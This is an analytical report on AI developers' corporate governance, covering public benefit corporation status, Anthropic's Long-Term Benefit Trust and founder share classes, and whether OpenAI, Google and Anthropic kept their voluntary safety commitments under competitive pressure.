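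Weiss doubts that careful directors need a special legal form. The directors of an ordinary company may spend money on safety if they believe that unsafe AI is bad for business, which is easy to believe given the risk of lawsuits, scandals and new regulation. Courts rarely second-guess such decisions. Investors can also agree in advance not to sue over certain decisions, and venture capitalists seldom sue founders because other founders would then avoid them. This last protection weakens once a company goes public, because it then has thousands of owners who don't need founders' goodwill.

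In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a shareholder of Meta, an ordinary corporation that develops its own AI models, argued that its directors should consider the damage its pursuit of profit did to the wider economy, where most of its investors also owned shares in other companies. A Delaware court dismissed the case in 2024. In a passage that Greco and Guarnera quote, the court held that directors must seek to maximise the company's own long-term value for its stockholders. Meta's directors may therefore protect outsiders when doing so benefits stockholders in the long run, and a court would probably accept their word that it does.

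In practice Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, makes the choice, since he controls the vote, with 61% according to The Texas Lawbook. He can pursue his plans through a bad quarter, which gives him the long time horizon that stewardship theory recommends, but he has no legal duty to make those plans serve the public. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, found that Alphabet's founders used similar power to fund decade-long bets that paid off, while at many other companies it entrenched failure.

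Weiss is right about most everyday decisions, but PBC status matters when a company is for sale. If a reckless buyer made a high offer for an ordinary AI company, the board would have trouble accepting a lower one from a careful buyer. After the MPower decision, a PBC's board can accept the lower offer.

The status also helps directors who want to be frank about their motives. Weiss cites scholars who think the duty to maximise shareholders' wealth is practically unenforceable unless directors admit to putting someone else first. In 2010, for example, a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence at the classified-advertising site Craigslist, whose controlling owners had been open about putting its community ahead of profit. Leaders of AI companies often make such statements, and PBC status lets them do so without giving a disgruntled investor evidence to use in court.

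### How listed benefit corporations have behaved

Few public benefit corporations (PBCs) have listed on the stock market. Before 2020, the only listed PBC was Laureate Education, according to ImpactAlpha's *A stock market test for stakeholder capitalism*. About a dozen more followed within 18 months, including the insurer Lemonade. Kiplinger's *What Are Public Benefit Corporations (PBCs)?* names the glasses company Warby Parker as another early example. Even in 2024, Dammann had only 19 listed PBCs to study.

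In early 2021, the software company Veeva Systems became the first listed company to convert to a public benefit corporation (PBC), with more than 99% support from its shareholders. The vote suggests that they did not expect the change to cost them much.

Venture capitalists also seem relaxed about PBC status. Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, in *The Future or Fancy?*, found that investors increasingly saw PBCs as capable of earning an acceptable return, although PBC status may have been a secondary factor in their decisions. They expected such investment to stay with smaller, newly formed companies in the medium term, but OpenAI and Anthropic have been very large exceptions.

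Supporters of the form put more weight on its effect inside a company. *A Strong First Step* (2026) presents the case that regular reporting makes a board review its past decisions, and that committing to the form helps create a culture. This is plausible, and resembles stewardship theory's argument that people work harder for aims they have adopted as their own. A good test would compare companies before and after they converted, but few large companies have converted. An insurer or a spectacles company also rarely has to choose between its revenue and the safety of millions of strangers, so its record would be weak evidence of how an AI developer would choose.

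### How xAI dropped its status

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, was a benefit corporation for about a year. It registered in Nevada that March as an ordinary company and changed its charter in April, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety. Its new purpose was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Nevada law also required it to publish a yearly report on that impact, as The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explained.

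In May 2024 xAI quietly amended its charter again and gave up its benefit-corporation status. It still called itself a Nevada benefit corporation in court filings in the lawsuit against OpenAI that November and in May 2025. The change became news only in August 2025. The filings may have been a lawyer's oversight, but the public did not know for 15 months that xAI had dropped its public-benefit duty, which suggests that the duty had little visible effect while it lasted.

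Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion, as The Next Web (2026) reported. SpaceX listed its shares in June. Musk was to control more than 82% of the votes at the listing, according to AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026). Only holders of a special class of shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he controls that class.

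In a listed Delaware public benefit corporation, $2 million in shares would be enough to sue over the public purpose. By contrast, SpaceX shareholders need 3% of the company to sue its directors on its behalf. Tully (2026), in *'It's crazy'*, estimated that stake at $45 billion at the expected valuation and concluded that probably only Musk owned enough.

SpaceX also claims to serve humanity, since its mission includes protecting the species from extinction by settling other planets. Ervine (2026) reports in *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes 'Moonshot' Literal* that one of Musk's share awards pays out only if a million people live on Mars and the company reaches certain market values. The award that replaced his xAI shares depends on market value and data centres in space, neither of which measures whether xAI's models are safe.

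xAI's history shows why benefit status is weak evidence of stewardship. An opportunist can adopt it as easily as a steward can, and can drop it when it becomes inconvenient. Delaware law does let a company make a more expensive promise. Its charter can require public reports every year and certification by an outside body, and it can make a failure to balance a breach of loyalty, which would expose directors to damages. Weiss adds that any company, PBC or not, can give a safety-minded shareholder a veto over particular decisions, although other shareholders might challenge the veto in court. A developer that adopted all of these would give outsiders a much better reason to believe it.

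### Google DeepMind's search for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's managers had spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure like those nonprofits use, arguing that no single company should control powerful AI. Google called off the talks that year. DeepMind remained part of an ordinary company, and its parent, Alphabet, decides how much independence it has.

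Alphabet's control mattered in February 2025, when Google rewrote its AI principles. The 2018 version had listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. The new version omitted the list. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defended the change in a blog post with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. They pointed to global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead in AI.

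PBC status would probably not have preserved the list. Directors with a duty to balance shareholder and public interests could have given the same explanation for dropping it. That explanation is serious, since a democratic country's army may be safer with good AI than without it. An independent board with a veto might have kept the list, or at least forced a public argument about it. But DeepMind would still have relied on Google for money and computing power, the kind of dependence that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023.

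### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term *amoral drift* for the process by which companies abandon commitments to a public purpose. They argue that listed companies drift towards profit because directors fear a takeover and wrongly believe that the law forbids them to consider anything else. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applies this theory to AI developers.

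In a hypothetical example of the takeover threat, an AI company has a billion shares worth $100 each. A bidder offers $110 a share and plans to scrap the company's safety tests. Scrapping them would do $30 billion of harm to outsiders, while the shareholders would gain $10 billion from the sale. Someone who owned the whole company would refuse if he gave other people's losses more than a third of the weight he gave his own gains. But a shareholder with 100 shares gains $1,000 by selling, and his decision has almost no effect on whether the bid succeeds. He doesn't feel responsible for the harm, so he sells, and so does nearly everyone else. Directors who expect this may scrap the tests themselves to raise the share price and keep bidders away.

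PBC law corrects directors' mistaken view of their duties, and the MPower decision lets them turn down a higher price. But PBC law does not change what a small shareholder gains by selling. Hart and Zingales suggest stronger defences, such as giving the founder shares with extra votes or setting up a board like a charitable foundation's.

The cases of xAI and Google don't fit the theory well. xAI was a private company controlled by its founder, so no hostile bidder could have threatened it, and Alphabet's founders have the extra votes that Hart and Zingales recommend. Both companies still loosened their commitments. Competition for customers, government contracts and talent seems a more likely cause than the threat of takeover, and founder control doesn't protect a company's commitments from that pressure if the founder wants to win.

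*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* also doubts that PBC status would have helped OpenAI's board in 2023 against its "superstakeholders", meaning staff and suppliers with equity. It proposes changing their financial incentives. Employees could receive more shares if the company met safety targets. A company could also borrow money that it would not have to repay if it achieved its social goals, or issue cheap debt that would convert into shares if it abandoned its mission, diluting other shareholders' stakes.

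Each idea has a practical weakness. Share awards usually pay out after about three years, while some dangers could take much longer to appear, and few investors may want to lend on such terms. Somebody must also decide whether the company has met its safety targets, and a board that has drifted from the company's public purpose would be a poor judge. The chapter favors giving that decision to an outside body modeled on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

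## Can Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust overrule its founders and investors?

Anthropic's trust can outvote the founders on the company's board, but only when all four of the trust's directors are in office and vote together. The trust has no say in most shareholder votes, which the founders have controlled since Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Ordinary investors have very little power over the trust or the founders.

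### The design of 2023

Anthropic's argument for the trust starts with the general public, which cannot charge the company for the risks it creates, whereas customers, workers and suppliers can bargain over terms. Directors have little reason to worry about the public, because shareholders elect them and can remove or sue them. Anthropic therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", which votes on directors but gains nothing when the share price rises.

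The trust elects directors through a special class of shares, Class T. These entitled it to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. It was to have a majority within four years in any case. Anthropic expected the trust to leave everyday business alone and concentrate on extreme events, for example by making sure the company's leaders had good reason to check future models for catastrophic risks before racing to release them.

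Five trustees run the trust. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees now serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. They are not entirely independent of the company. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees, according to an account that the lawyers who designed the trust wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Trustees can ask for any information they reasonably need, but the company can withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' secrets, so a trustee who asked how a bank was using Claude might get an incomplete answer.

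Anthropic regarded the trust as an experiment and wanted a way to undo it. Most changes need the trustees' agreement, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without their consent. Anthropic's lawyers described this as a failsafe that protects stockholders. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power, but neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave the percentages.

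*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, criticised this clause. The trust is meant to restrain people with a great deal of money at stake, yet they could apparently rewrite or abolish it. Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could act against its stockholders' wishes.

### Vacancies and appointments

The trust appointed its first director, Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent, in 2024. By April 2026 it had added Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. When Narasimhan was appointed, Anthropic announced that the trust's directors now made up a majority of the board, which had grown to seven seats. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston answered "Kinda" to his own question of whether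 Anthropic had kept its promise, although the majority came more than a year before the September 2027 deadline he gives.

But the majority lasted only a few weeks, because Kreps resigned in May. The trust had not replaced him by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors appointed by the trust and three others: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation at the time let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so for more than four months Dario Amodei could have won any vote that split the board along those lines.

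There may never have been such a vote, and a few months is not long to find a good director. But the trust can remove the directors it appoints, so it could have filled the seat temporarily while it searched.

The trustees have changed even more than the directors. Only one of the original five, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still a trustee in October 2026. Shah chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, named the other three trustees: Stubbs; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. The fifth seat was empty.

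The trustee seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, had left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Anthropic (2026) had announced him as a trustee in January. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar went easy on the company in the hope of a job there. Still, a trustee who might want a job at the company has something to gain from pleasing its managers, even if he owns no shares. Many governments make officials wait before they join an industry they have overseen, and the trust could adopt a similar rule.

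Anthropic said in its prospectus that the trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They are now weakest in AI safety. Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist and original trustee, left the trust and later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. None of the four trustees in October had made a career in the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

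This matters because of what Weiss calls competence problems. Trustees who cannot judge a safety test must rely on Anthropic's staff to interpret it, or on directors who have the same difficulty. The board's safety committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan's experience is relevant because a drug company has to prove that its products are safe before it sells them. The comparison is limited, however, because drug companies have to convince a regulator that can refuse approval. Stubbs, a physicist who advises the US government on defence and technology, should also be able to tell good technical evidence from bad.

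Outsiders have had to judge the trust's power without seeing its rules. On 22 October, four days before Anthropic filed its public prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust's governing terms were still undisclosed. A voting agreement, to which the trust appeared to be a party, was also unpublished. loops noted that this agreement might oblige the trust to choose directors in certain ways. If it does, the trust has less control over the board than its power to appoint four directors suggests.

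### Five kinds of share

Before Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, its founders had no extra votes. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, according to a person close to it cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. In September, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a structure that would let its seven co-founders together control most votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

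The October prospectus set out five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | Share in profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | The trust, which has a single share | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
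| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which has a single share | No | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The founders' Class F share keeps 50.1% of the general vote however many new shares Anthropic sells. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that public investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic's new charitable fund received 846.8 million Class N shares, roughly 5% of the company. These figures imply that each founder owns roughly 1.4% of Anthropic, and that together the founders control the general vote with about 10% of the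 shares.

No founder can use the Class F share alone. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. With all seven taking part, four must agree, so Dario and Daniela Amodei need at least two of the other five. At Meta and SpaceX, by contrast, one man controls the vote. Anthropic's founders have worked together for years, though, and may seldom disagree about anything important. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann, whom Anthropic also calls a co-founder, has no part in the decision.

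### Counting votes on the board

According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the listing left the trust with four of the seven board seats and gave the founders control of the other three. Investors had elected Razavi to one of those three, but the founders' votes now decide who holds that seat.

If the safety team warned about a new model, the board might vote on whether to delay its release, with the trust's directors in favour of a delay and the others against it.

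| Situation | For the delay | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the directors are present and each group votes together | 4 | 3 | The board delays the model. |
| One of the trust's seats is empty | 3 | 3 | The chief executive breaks the tie, if the rule from before the listing still applies. |
| One of the trust's directors sides with the founders | 3 | 4 | The company releases the model. |

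The trust therefore needs the vote of every director it appointed. It cannot tell them how to vote, because they have to use their own judgement, but it can replace a director it is unhappy with. Replacing a director takes time, and the company might release the model first.

The board might not vote on the release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit rule that leaves decisions about dangerous models to the board. Unless the directors insist on making such a decision themselves, it will fall to executives, several of whom are founders. The trust does get advance notice of some major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to another party, and it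 could use that time to alert its directors.

If the trust-appointed directors voted together, they could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive by four votes to three. They could not remove him from the board, because the founders' votes decide who holds his seat. Unlike Sam Altman, who lost both his job and his board seat at OpenAI in 2023, Amodei would remain a director, with two allies on the board and the support of a majority of the shareholder vote.

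Under Delaware law, a company generally cannot merge with another or amend its charter unless the board approves and shareholders then vote in favour. The trust's directors could therefore refuse to sell Anthropic to a reckless buyer, and the founders could vote down a sale that those directors wanted. Anthropic would generally also need both approvals to give up its status as a public benefit corporation. This is an improvement on xAI, which dropped that status without telling the public.

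### Could employees tip the balance?

The founders can control at most three board seats on their own, but Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that they can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees get their votes from the Class E shares, which Popular AI describes as covering "specified protections", so their power must be narrow. But one seat decides who controls the board, so even a narrow power could be enough to overrule the trust.

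Employees could, for example, vote on one of the trust's four appointments. Suppose the trust chooses a director who wants slower releases, and the founders object. If the employees could only reject her, the seat would stay empty until the trust found someone acceptable. Meanwhile, the board would be split three to three, which could again leave the decision to the chief executive. If the founders and employees could fill the seat themselves, the founders' side would hold four of the seven seats and the trust would lose its majority.

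Employees may not have such a vote. Anthropic doesn't mention one in its summary on the cover of the prospectus, but it says there that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, which leaves room for an exception. If employees do have a vote, the trust's power depends a good deal on how freely they can use it. They work for the founders, and many own shares that would lose value if Anthropic fell behind its rivals. But they also include many of the people best able to recognise a dangerous model, so they might sometimes side with the trust.

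### Does the shareholders' override still work?

In May 2026, before the new share classes existed, Fried and Reiter called the failsafe a "kill switch". By their account, a supermajority of stockholders could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. AI Lab Watch had treated this power as a defect, but Fried and Reiter thought it made Anthropic safer, because trustees who know that investors can dismiss them have a reason to avoid a fight like the one at OpenAI in 2023. If the trustees start one anyway, investors can remove them before they do much damage.

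It is unclear whether investors still have that power. In the September certificate of incorporation, loops found nothing that would let shareholders overrule the trust. Converting the trust's Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. Any power to overrule the trust must therefore have been in the unpublished trust agreement, and whether investors can still use it depends on which votes that agreement counts.

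Suppose the override requires 75% of all shareholder votes, an invented figure, and counts the founders' Class F votes. Nobody could use it without the founders, because public investors have at most 49.9% of the votes. The founders would start with 50.1% and need another 24.9 points, or about half of the Class A votes, some of which they own themselves. At a threshold of 85%, they would need about 70% of the Class A votes.

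That would change Fried and Reiter's argument, because the trustees would no longer have to fear investors acting alone and would have less reason to avoid harming them. They would instead have to fear founders and investors acting together, which is the combination the trust most needs to be able to resist. If the agreement counts only shares with a claim on profits, the Class F share would not matter and investors might still be able to act alone. Even then, they would find it harder than before, because a listed company has many shareholders to persuade.

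Anthropic has at least considered that the trust might lose its share. Reuters reported, in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, that directors would still have to follow the rules on public benefit if the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, which would then depend on public benefit corporation law.

### Protection from investors, or from everyone?

Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The argument for giving them extra votes is that shareholders in a listed company may press for quick profits. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the votes were meant to help insulate the founders from that pressure.

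The theory of amoral drift supports this defence. The earlier hostile bid would be worth $10 billion to shareholders and cost outsiders $30 billion. A sole owner would refuse it if they gave other people's losses more than a third of the weight they gave their own gains. Founders with 10% of the shares and a majority of the votes would gain only $1 billion, so they would refuse if they gave those losses more than a thirtieth of the weight. Each of Anthropic's founders has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Once they have done so, their gain would fall to $200 million and the fraction to 1/150.

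Founders with so little at stake lose little by being generous to the public or careless with investors' money. If they make a mistake that costs shareholders $10 billion, they bear $1 billion of it now and $200 million after their gifts. Agency theorists worry about this kind of separation between ownership and control. Investors do not seem to have suffered from it elsewhere. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. Companies with a single class did slightly worse than comparable stocks. However, a company can produce good returns for shareholders while harming the public.

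Critics reply that the founders now answer to very few people. They control the general vote, hold the top jobs and fill three seats on the board. The trust's control over the other four seats makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so its committee for nominating directors doesn't have to be independent. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust is meant to be independent of the managers, but its power has made it easier for one of them to influence who joins the board.

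That leaves the trustees as the founders' main overseers, and Frazier called their selection "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trust has good legal powers for the job but no public record of using them against the founders' wishes, and its long vacancy in 2026 suggests that the trustees did not think they might urgently need their majority. They might also find, as OpenAI's directors did, that votes are not enough. Amazon and Google have no votes through their Class N shares, but both supply Anthropic with computing power, and the founders could probably take many of the staff with them if they left.

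The case for the founders' extra votes is strongest when a hostile bidder or impatient shareholders threaten the mission. The votes don't protect the public if the founders decide to take a risk the public would reject, perhaps because they believe Anthropic must stay ahead of less careful rivals. The public then has to rely on the trust's four directors.

The founders will lose their Class F share, and with it their control, if for 90 days fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it. The board will then divide into three groups whose members serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a takeover harder. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Until then, according to Dina, the founders can confidentially name a ranked list of successors, so the public may not know who is next in line.

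## Have AI developers kept their safety commitments under competitive pressure?

The directors whom Anthropic's trust appoints could more easily demand a delay if the company had already publicly promised one, as it had until February 2026. Safety frameworks and similar promises are the assurance that deals most directly with dangerous models, because companies are supposed to use them to decide what they will do before money is at stake. Developers have kept many of these promises, but they have missed, reinterpreted or withdrawn several of those that were most expensive to keep.

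### How a voluntary commitment works

Suppose a restaurant puts up a sign promising to close its kitchen if it ever has a rat problem. The head chef decides whether two rats count as a problem and trigger the promise, and the owner can change the sign overnight, so customers can rely on it only as far as they trust the chef and the owner. They would need much less trust if a city inspector counted the rats and the owner needed the city's consent to change the sign.

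AI developers usually both write their own safety rules and apply them. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's executives decided whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

A California law, SB 53, now gives such promises some force by allowing fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, though nobody yet knows what counts as a violation (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The fine is tiny for the largest developers, and a developer can avoid it by weakening its framework first. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy might not break the law. Nathan Calvin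 of the advocacy group Encode AI has criticised the compliance framework as weaker, in a list of complaints that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

### OpenAI's computing power and its rivals' safeguards

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on aligning AI systems much more intelligent than people, which means making them pursue the goals their developers intend. The company pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the work over four years. Compute means computing power, which AI developers never have enough of. The pledge had no yearly schedule, and outsiders had no way to check it. It would also shrink as a share of OpenAI's computing power as the company grew. If the total rose tenfold, the pledged amount would be only 2% of it.

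In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its new Superalignment team. Less than a year later both of the team's leaders had left, and OpenAI had disbanded it. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about six people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power. In August 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the pledge as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. The new pledge was more generous because it was no longer tied to the 2023 supply, but it was also much looser, because "safety" can include filters that OpenAI would need anyway to sell its products.

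OpenAI's other contested promise concerns its rivals. When it revised its safety framework in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only after confirming that the risks had changed, announcing the adjustment publicly, and determining that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

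Adopting this clause broke no promise, and the clause usefully states its trigger in advance. But OpenAI judges whether the conditions are met, and the clause could be dangerous if other developers have similar ones. If four developers each use ten safeguards and a fifth releases a model with five, each of the four could drop to six and still claim to be more careful than the fifth. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

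### Google's late reports

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They promised to define the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They also promised to tell the public how they were carrying out these commitments, except where doing so would increase risks or reveal sensitive commercial information.

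Google had its framework ready on time but was criticised for its reports on individual models. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and within days anyone could use it for free. Google published a safety report about three weeks after the release, and critics said it lacked detail. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaching the Seoul commitments.

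Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that the March release had been experimental. The Seoul text set no deadline for reports on individual models, so the accusation depends on how one reads a general promise of openness. But Google had made a more specific promise to the White House in 2023, to publish reports on all significant new public releases. A model that anyone can use is public even if it is labelled experimental. The label also cannot explain the delay for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google made generally available in February 2025 before it published a safety report.

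These lapses were less obviously harmful than releasing an unsafe model, because Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. But they kept outsiders from examining the test results until the public was already using the model.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels and tied each level to a set of safeguards. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic originally wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety work fell behind. Anthropic later described the policy more firmly, as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had measures that kept the risks acceptable.

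Anthropic's promise always had an exception, whose history Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor bringing the world close to catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover cases where any developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic put the exception in a footnote, and many people took the promise to be unconditional. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

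On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would hold back a model if it could not keep the risks acceptable, unless the exception for rivals applied. | Anthropic no longer promises to pause, though it remains free to. |
| Security against theft by hostile governments | Anthropic required it for more capable models. | Anthropic recommends it for the whole industry. |
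| AI that automates AI research | Once a model could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make a case that it had controlled the risks. | The threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Public reporting | Reports on models and their safeguards | An assessment of overall risk every three to six months, and a list of non-binding safety goals |

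Anthropic's main reason, given in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeated an executive's blunter remark to *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

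Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in the post that announced the change. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, because models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge but passing didn't clearly show that they were dangerous. The US government had become less interested in regulating AI. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need. Experts at the research institute RAND had concluded that nobody could yet achieve the highest level of security, which is meant to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model.

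This last reason is convincing, but it reflects badly on the original promise. Anthropic had left its higher safety levels largely undefined, hoping that governments would be helping by the time it reached them. It had therefore promised to stop unless it met certain conditions, without being able to describe the point at which it would stop or knowing how to meet the conditions.

Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, having to pause while others continued, "has not yet arisen", so it could have kept the promise and used the exception when it needed to. Williams and Freund reply that this approach would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its models added little to the risk even when they added a lot, and to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold.

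Anthropic may already have been close to that position. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, it judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but conceded in a log (Anthropic, 2026) that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The rewrite then replaced that threshold with a higher one. Similarly, on 14 May 2025, eight days before putting its next security standard into effect, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model.

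These changes look like attempts to make the commitments easier to meet, but the log also contains evidence in the company's favour. Anthropic had promised reports on sabotage risk when it released the previous model, so it published one for Claude Opus 4.6 even though it had judged that its policy did not require one. It also reported its own minor failures, including a set of tests that it finished three days late in 2024. It responded to that delay by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, so that staff would not rush them.

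Opinion on the rewrite remains divided. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, and valued the new risk reports, which also cover some models Anthropic uses only internally. Their main reservation was that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress.

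Anthropic has since given its trust a larger role. If the company justifies a decision to go ahead partly by comparing its risks with those of rivals, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. Since April 2026, the trust can also request an outside review of any report and must approve the reviewers. These powers are a real check on the company's judgment, though a much weaker one than a rule that would halt a model.

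### Three sets of scores

Individual cases can mislead, because critics naturally pick the worst ones. Three systematic studies cover more companies, and they measure different things.

| Study | What it scores | Companies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2025 | Conduct that companies disclosed up to the end of 2024 | 16 | From 13% to 83%, average 53% |
| Safety frameworks, December 2025 | Promises on paper | 12 | From 8% to 34%, median 18% |
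| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | A mixture of promises and conduct | 9 | From F to C+ |

The first study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to testing whether companies kept their commitments. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, including commitments to test models, secure them against theft and report their limitations. Apple joined in 2024. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offered rewards to people who found security flaws, and searched each company's own publications for evidence. OpenAI scored highest and Apple lowest.

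Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. A company might have excellent security but keep the details private to avoid helping thieves. Some of the 11 also build few models of their own, so the commitment barely applied to them. The scores probably understate what secretive companies do, and they don't show whether a company would have done the same things without promising anything.

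Stelling and colleagues assessed how much the frameworks promise, not whether companies kept those promises. They compared 12 frameworks with 65 criteria drawn mainly from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, on a version of its policy that still included the pause. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of them could promise much more by adopting what other companies already include.

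Vague commitments make it harder to tell when a company has broken its word. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing. A company that says it may consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing. A developer could therefore comply fully with a nearly worthless framework and look better than one that promised more and fell slightly short.

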